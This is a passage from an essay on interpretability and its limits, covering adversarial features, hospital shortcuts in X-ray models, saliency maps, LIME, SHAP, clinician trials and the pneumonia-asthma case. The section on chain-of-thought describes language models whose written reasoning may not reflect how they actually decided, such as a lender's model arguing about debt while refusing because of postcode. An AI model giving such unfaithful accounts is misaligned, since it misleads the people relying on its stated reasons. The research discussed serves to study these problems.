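Unusual inputs are a further difficulty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire studies, argues that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. It calls for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on nonsense, and on prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. On ordinary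 text, describing a neuron as one that fires at the word "Colorado" may not meet that standard. Descriptions would be most valuable for an applicant or patient unlike those in the training data, but in such cases a neuron is also most likely to do something its description does not mention.

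## Features that predict well but match no human concept

Someone who could examine every neuron in a network might still have no words for what the neurons respond to. Training rewards whatever lowers the loss, so a network may rely on patterns that people cannot see, or on ones they can see but would never accept as a reason for a prediction, such as the marker a technician placed in the corner of an X-ray. Even a small network can therefore be hard to understand.

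### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. A photograph of a dog may look the same to a person after the change, while the network labels it "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the faint changes often carry real information about the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the network's errors as a malfunction.

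"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change anyone could make to each input, and non-robust if such changes can destroy or reverse it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two, because both lower the loss.

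Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features can predict labels by themselves. They first trained an ordinary network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training image, they picked a target class, changed the pixels slightly until the network assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

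With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so that every dog became, say, a "horse". A network that learned only from what a person can see in these images would call a real dog a horse, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The new network must have learned to recognize dogs from the faint changes that made the first network classify other images as dogs. Since this worked on untouched photographs, they must contain the same faint patterns.

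Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of its output can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails, for example, leaves out part of what determined the output.

Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) later narrowed the finding by showing that the tiny changes can also carry traces of robust features. A linear model using only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target set. After training on the stricter set it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not affect the 43.7% result.

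Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples with no useful content by finding changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a fresh network 0.8% of the time, while changes made in the usual way fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the relabelled examples classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Some adversarial examples are therefore just flaws in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their argument depends only on the existence of some adversarial examples with useful content.

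In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They made a version of a 200-class photograph collection that contained only such features. A network trained on it with labels kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have had with natural images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept only 14%. With robust features alone, the labelled network kept 88% and the diffusion model 86%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a fair reason not to call them "real". However, a hospital that trains a network on labelled scans may still get such features.

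Some of these features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns linked to patterns people recognize.

### How a hospital's marker becomes evidence of disease

Shortcuts can be perfectly visible. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 10 do. A shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. Each hospital also uses its own style of marker to show which side is left. The share of films with pneumonia is then:

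| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 240 of 380 (63%) | 60 of 620 (10%) |
| Marker B | 8 of 206 (4%) | 2 of 794 (0.3%) |

A network that minimizes its loss on these films will learn the four percentages. It will assign a higher risk to a clear film from hospital A than to a hospital B film with a shadow, which is correct for these 2,000 patients.

Medical researchers usually score such a network by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the shadow alone gives an AUC of 0.80, the marker alone gives 0.78, and the two together give 0.90. At a third hospital, where each style of marker appears on half the films regardless of disease, the network's AUC falls to 0.65,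 which is lower than if it had never learned about the markers.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia labels appeared on 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai ones, partly because the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

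Ranking the films by hospital alone gave 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test films from NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to the metal markers, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. In a sample of NIH films, nearly three quarters of the regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

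The pneumonia network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but it ranked patients there no worse than at either of its home hospitals, where it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at NIH alone. The 0.931 was high largely because telling the two hospitals apart raised the score on their combined test. Scoring each hospital separately reveals this without outside data or a look inside the network.

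Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the rates of disease. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on films from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on films from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the hospital as evidence.

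Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's ward films from its emergency department films without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers later discovered that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

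### COVID-19 detectors

Many published COVID-19 detectors were an even more extreme case. They were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector, using positive X-rays from a public collection of images from journal articles and websites, and negative X-rays from NIH.

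The detector's AUC was 0.992 on new films from those sources and 0.76 on films from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the films all came from one region. Its AUC fell from 0.995 on Spanish films to 0.70 on the first collection. Simpler models had similar gaps.

They also swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative film, which raised the detector's probability of COVID-19 for the negative film from about one in a million to about one half. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had so large an effect. This test used only one pair of films, but moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the probability sharply.

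These detectors probably harmed few patients. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used them, since hospitals had a laboratory test. But much of the research on them was wasted. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

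### Medical foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes as a network that learns general visual features from large collections of unlabelled images. Developers then adapt it to a particular diagnosis using relatively few labels. One might hope that learning features without diagnoses would make a model less likely to encode which hospital an image came from.

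*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test called PathoROB, which covered 20 foundation models for pathology and 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by medical centre than by biology. When the testers deliberately made the centre predict the label, they found that greater access to such technical cues was associated with errors in diagnosis.

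The same review warns that a model may represent the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. This caution also applies to Zech and colleagues' hospital-naming network, so their experiment with controlled disease rates is the better evidence. The review also notes that training a model to ignore differences between groups can remove a shortcut, a medically real difference, or both.

Tests with edited X-rays in *RoentMod* (2025) suggest that current chest X-ray models that learn many diagnoses at once may use signs of one condition as evidence for another that often accompanies it. Other cues are invisible to doctors. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that age, sex and race can act as unintended predictors in several kinds of scan.

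### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce identical outputs but work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output for every possible input. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so these networks are unusually easy to inspect.

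The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture, and the copy looks identical. The bred network is orderly inside. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can alter the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, the images its neurons produce are a disorganized patchwork, and changing a weight distorts the whole skull.

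Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms (fractured), and mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other (entangled). They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too. One of their examples is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that added 3, 2 and 4 correctly when the objects were pencils, pens and erasers, but not when they were chickens, ducks and geese. This is thin evidence from an old model, and they accept that such signs can disappear as models grow.

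The skull networks are toys, and people had steered the bred one towards pictures they found interesting, so the comparison does not show how a diagnostic network is organized. It does prove that a test on every possible input can fail to distinguish an orderly network from a fractured one. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants that picture, but it could matter to engineers who want to retrain the network for a new task. It could also matter wherever training examples are sparse, and nobody can test a diagnostic network on every possible patient.

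### What outside data can catch

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut without examining the model's internals, but only if the shortcut stops working there. The tests in Indiana and Valencia succeeded for this reason. A good score at one outside hospital is weaker evidence that the model uses no shortcut, because that hospital may share equipment or practices with the first.

Some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead. It might score well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss a collapsed lung in someone who has just arrived at an emergency department and has no tube. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that shortcuts explain part of their detector's remaining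 accuracy in Spain, because networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. They did not measure how much the detector depended on either.

A better-chosen test can catch such cases without examining the model's internals. Films of untreated collapsed lungs would expose a model that detects only the tubes, just as swapping markers exposed the COVID-19 detector. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks each trained to predict the diagnosis from one suspected cue. Image sharpness and contrast were enough to do better than chance in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

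But researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test for it. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers because saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, had pointed to them. A second network, trained to make negative films look positive, also kept altering the markers. The swap, which required only the detector's outputs, then confirmed the suspicion. For cues that nobody can see, researchers can image the same tissue on several scanners and check whether the diagnosis changes. This would expose a cue that comes from the scanner, but not one from the patient, such as a faint trace of age or sex.

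## Explanations made after the fact, and how they fail

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to see that their COVID-19 detector might depend on the markers in X-rays, then confirmed it by swapping the markers. But hospitals and banks usually want an explanation method to give the reason for one prediction, in a form that a doctor or applicant can use without running an experiment. Several methods will produce such an explanation for any opaque model and any input, but the explanation may be wrong.

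### Heat maps from gradients

Backpropagation, which computes the slopes used in training, can continue back to the pixels and calculate how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A gradient heat map colours each pixel by this slope.

A slope measures only the effect of a tiny change in an input. Suppose a model's output rises in step with an input until both reach 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The Integrated Gradients method averages the slope along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input, and multiplies that average by the distance between them. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1.

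Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map of image regions.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only the model's outputs. For a photograph, it works as follows:

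1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few patches, say ten, that reproduces the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. The sum only has to approximate the model near the one input, which is much easier than approximating it everywhere. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten known features per prediction, it recovered over 90% of those features. But they point out that no list of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", and that a weighted sum will fit badly if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input.

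### Shapley values

A third method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to divide a prediction among its features, under the name SHAP. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed.

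Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two facts, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 20% |
| High debt | 10% | 60% |

The average risk is 25%, and an applicant with high debt and a missed payment gets 60%. Someone who knew only about the debt would expect (10 + 60)/2 = 35%, and someone who knew only about the missed payment would expect (20 + 60)/2 = 40%. Debt therefore adds 35 − 25 = 10 points if it is learned first and 60 − 40 = 20 if it is learned second, for an average of 15. The missed payment adds 15 or 25, for an average of 20. The two averages add up to 35 points, the gap between 60% and 25%.

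Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values to share out credit, but applicants seldom ask for that. The score of 15 does not indicate that paying off the debt would lower this applicant's risk from 60% to 20%, a drop of 40 points.

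### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps and maps that combined Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM stayed almost the same, even when the whole network was random.

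With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks had become random. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A map that outlines a lung may therefore contain no information about the diagnosis.

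*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore inconclusive, and so is passing it, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Researchers can also compare the maps with human judgement. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a team tested seven methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays, and the maps located the signs of disease less well than experts did. This result is hard to interpret. If a map highlights a corner marker instead of the lung, the map may misrepresent what the network used, or the network may have actually relied on the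 marker.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

A refused applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, including most neural networks, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can do no better at answering this than random guessing. The theorem applies to every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on some baseline set of cases. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

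If a model's only feature is debt, completeness forces debt's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models both predict a 60% risk at a debt of $10,000, and both average 25% over all applicants. Near $10,000, the first model's prediction rises with debt and the second's falls. Both models give debt a score of +35, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether more or less debt would lower the predicted risk. In general, changing a model's outputs for quite different applicants can produce any score for one applicant without changing the model's behaviour near that applicant.

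The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, and compared the results with the methods' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues propose the slow but direct method of changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can reliably show whether a model responds to any of ten pixels, provided its output can't change too abruptly.

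### Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

Suppose two credit agencies record an applicant's debts, and their figures A and B always agree. One lender's model computes 3A − B and another's computes 3B − A. Since A equals B, both models return 2A for everyone, so no accuracy test on these applicants could distinguish them. For a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut formula explains a prediction by multiplying each feature's weight by its distance from the average. If an applicant's debts are one unit above average, the formula assigns +3 to A and −1 to B for the first model, and −1 to A and +3 to B for the second.

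The shortcut assumes that features vary independently, which A and B do not. Without that assumption, each figure scores +1 in both models. The two explanations now agree, but only because they leave out a real difference between the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, many models can be equally good and no method can simultaneously rank every feature, match what each model does, and give the same ranking for every model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends scoring groups of correlated features instead. A and B together score +2 in both models, which is correct and stable but doesn't show how either model uses the two figures.

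### Could an explanation be perfect?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a more general argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many explanations are simple models fitted to the outputs of an opaque one. They argue that the match cannot be perfect, because then "there would be no difference between the two" and a hospital could use the simple model alone. Because the match is imperfect, the stated reasons may not be the actual reasons for the opaque model's output. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

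This is a good argument against simple copies of a whole model, but many explanations attempt much less. For example, swapping a marker made one negative film look far more like COVID-19 to DeGrave and colleagues' detector. Anyone can state that fact without being able to replace the detector. A narrow explanation like this can be entirely true, as long as somebody has tested it and the reader knows how little it covers.

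Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) objected to explanations of single cases. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but that a doctor with one patient usually can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on an unwarranted intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the network may have responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels, so the doctor may feel reassured for no good reason.

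Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but an entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, is meaningful, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible basis for a prediction. This is an advantage of records over scans. But the failures Bilodeau and colleagues reported included some on tables of data, so the explanation the doctor judges may misrepresent how the model responds to glucose.

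### Checking a whole model

An auditor checking a model before release is in a better position than the doctor, because the auditor can look at many explanations and test what they suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in ones about atheism. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these accidental cues scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

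People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, could usually pick the better of two classifiers from explanations of how each had labelled a few messages. Test accuracy alone would have favoured the worse one. Other recruits improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total.

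In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. These students had taken machine-learning courses, and snow is easy to recognize in a highlighted patch. LIME would help less with the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which nobody can see even when a map shows where they are.

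The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* also recommends explanations for finding faults in models but not for justifying decisions about individual patients.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Supporters of explanations hope that a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the bad advice that comes with it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a biased one, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

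| Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biases were obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and the heat maps highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

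More recent evidence mostly supports this. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that people understood and trusted some kinds of explanation more than others, but its 118 participants were not experts, and trust helps only when the model is right.

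Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases in which the model's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a better-designed study that varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The review also found studies in which people relied too much on a model, particularly when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

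Explanations can evidently help in some settings, but we can't assume that they will. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, compared explanations with three other commonly studied factors. Of the four, the model's correctness and clinicians' prior views of AI had the most consistent effects.

### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can explain its answer by writing out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, known as a chain of thought. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn that these reasons can sound convincing but have no connection to how the model reached its answer. They assert this in their introduction without testing it, and they work at Guide Labs, which builds an alternative. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*,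 a medical review from October 2026, gives the same warning and notes that its field lacks tests of faithfulness.

How far we can trust a model's written reasoning probably depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. A Qwen model did far better on long mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, so the written steps, or at least the act of writing them, must have contributed to those answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 solved a three-step sum without writing any working. If a model can reach an answer that way, any reasoning it writes could be another after-the-fact explanation. Even when the model needs the text, it produces each word by a pass through the same opaque layers.

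Researchers can test a model's written reasoning much as they test other explanations. They can alter a step and see whether the answer changes, or change a fact that the text never mentions, such as a loan applicant's postcode, and see whether the answer changes. Without such tests, a reader can still check whether the argument is sound, which is useful when the question is whether a diagnosis or a proof is right. It is less useful to an applicant who has been refused a loan, because the lender's model could write a sound argument about the applicant's debts and still have refused the loan because of the postcode.

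## When a decision needs a prediction and when it needs a cause

A doctor who cannot trust an explanation of a model's output may still be able to use the output. As in credit scoring, that depends on whether an accurate forecast is enough or the doctor also needs to know what a treatment would change.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, offer a simple way to tell these decisions apart. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

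dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff when the outcome Y stays the same. Its size depends on Y, so the person deciding has to predict Y, and Kleinberg and colleagues call this term "prediction". The remaining term is the payoff from changing Y. Calculating it requires an estimate of how much the action affects Y, and they call it "causation".

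An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the causation term is zero when someone decides whether to carry one. If carrying it loses 1 point and getting soaked loses 10, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A falling barometer is a good reason to take it, although barometers don't cause rain. A rain dance is valuable only if it affects the rain, so the prediction term is zero, and a village can't use the barometer to find out whether dancing works.

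In a pure prediction problem, only the size of the forecast's errors matters. The model's weights need not correspond to causes, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned for forecasting give few guarantees that they do. Opaque models are best suited to decisions that need only a prediction.

### Hip and knee replacements

The main example is joint replacement for arthritis. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, while the benefit builds up over the rest of the patient's life, so it is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Among 98,090 patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010, 1.4% died within a month and another 4.2% within the year. On average, few of the operations look futile.

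Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and ranked the rest by their predicted risk of dying between one and twelve months after surgery. Of the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died in that period. They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of medium risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Reassigning operations from only the riskiest 1% would postpone surgery for about three people who would have lived for every two futile operations avoided.

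Even this example relies on some causal knowledge. The operation can kill, so Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, when surgery was most likely to have affected survival. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, and found that they had not sought more treatment for joint pain than other patients. The accuracy of the forecasts could not have settled either point.

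### How asthma came to look protective

Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit seems to need only a prediction, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In the mid-1990s a large research project trained models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. On another dataset their AUC was about 0.02 higher.

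A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and got help earlier. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

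The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in a network, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rule learner had. They knew several ways to correct it, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team preferred logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, because a person could change its asthma weight.

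Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. The model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps, few enough for a person to look at them all. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it recovered most of the neural networks' advantage over logistic regression.

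The graphs clearly showed the asthma pattern. They also showed two similar patterns that the original team had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because whoever recorded the data had entered normal heart rates as zero.

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing such a model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This is better than leaving the graph alone, but the records contain little evidence about people with asthma who went without intensive care, so a doctor has to estimate the height of the new graph. Caruana also warns that removing asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. Other features associated with asthma would probably then carry part of the pattern.

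### A correct forecast that gives the wrong advice

An invented example shows what went wrong. Suppose that a hospital sees 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 900 without, that it sends all those with asthma to intensive care, and that the death rates are:

| | Under present care | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 10% | 10% |

The hospital's records contain only the "present care" column. A model trained on them will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. If the hospital sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, 20 of the 100 with asthma will die instead of 5. A more accurate model of the same records would lead to the same decision. The hospital has treated what Kleinberg and colleagues call the causation term as zero, although sending a patient with asthma home raises the risk of death by 15 percentage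 points.

For other purposes, the 5% is the right figure. Caruana's example is an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside for patients who survive. As long as hospitals keep treating asthma aggressively, the company should use the lower risk.

Caruana and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to see what a model has learned before they use it on patients. Alex John London, who would rely on careful testing instead of explanation, argues that the model correctly forecast who dies under standard care, and that the mistake was to use it for a question that could not be answered from its data. The problem goes well beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome in the records reflects the care they received. London also thinks readable models carry a risk, because people may mistake a plausible association for a cause and act on it.

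London is right about what kind of mistake this was, and Caruana largely agrees, writing that whether a learned pattern is correct depends on what the model is for. But the 1990s team discovered the mistake because someone read a rule and asked the doctors about it. The team could in principle have asked beforehand whether the records showed how patients would fare at home. London suggests that even a simple model would have learned the danger of asthma from fuller records of treatment. Those records would need to include enough patients with asthma who had not gone to intensive care, and those patients may have been the mildest cases.

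People reading a model also notice only the patterns that look wrong. Suppose heart disease raised the risk of death to 40% at home but only 15% in hospital, compared with 10% for other patients. The graph would show heart disease raising the risk, as doctors would expect, so they would have no reason to notice that it understated the danger of sending these patients home.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

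If the hospital in the example sent its patients with asthma home, the model's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, because the patients it ranked as safe would die at twice the rate of the others. Monitoring would detect that drop, but it does not always give such a warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUC goes up.

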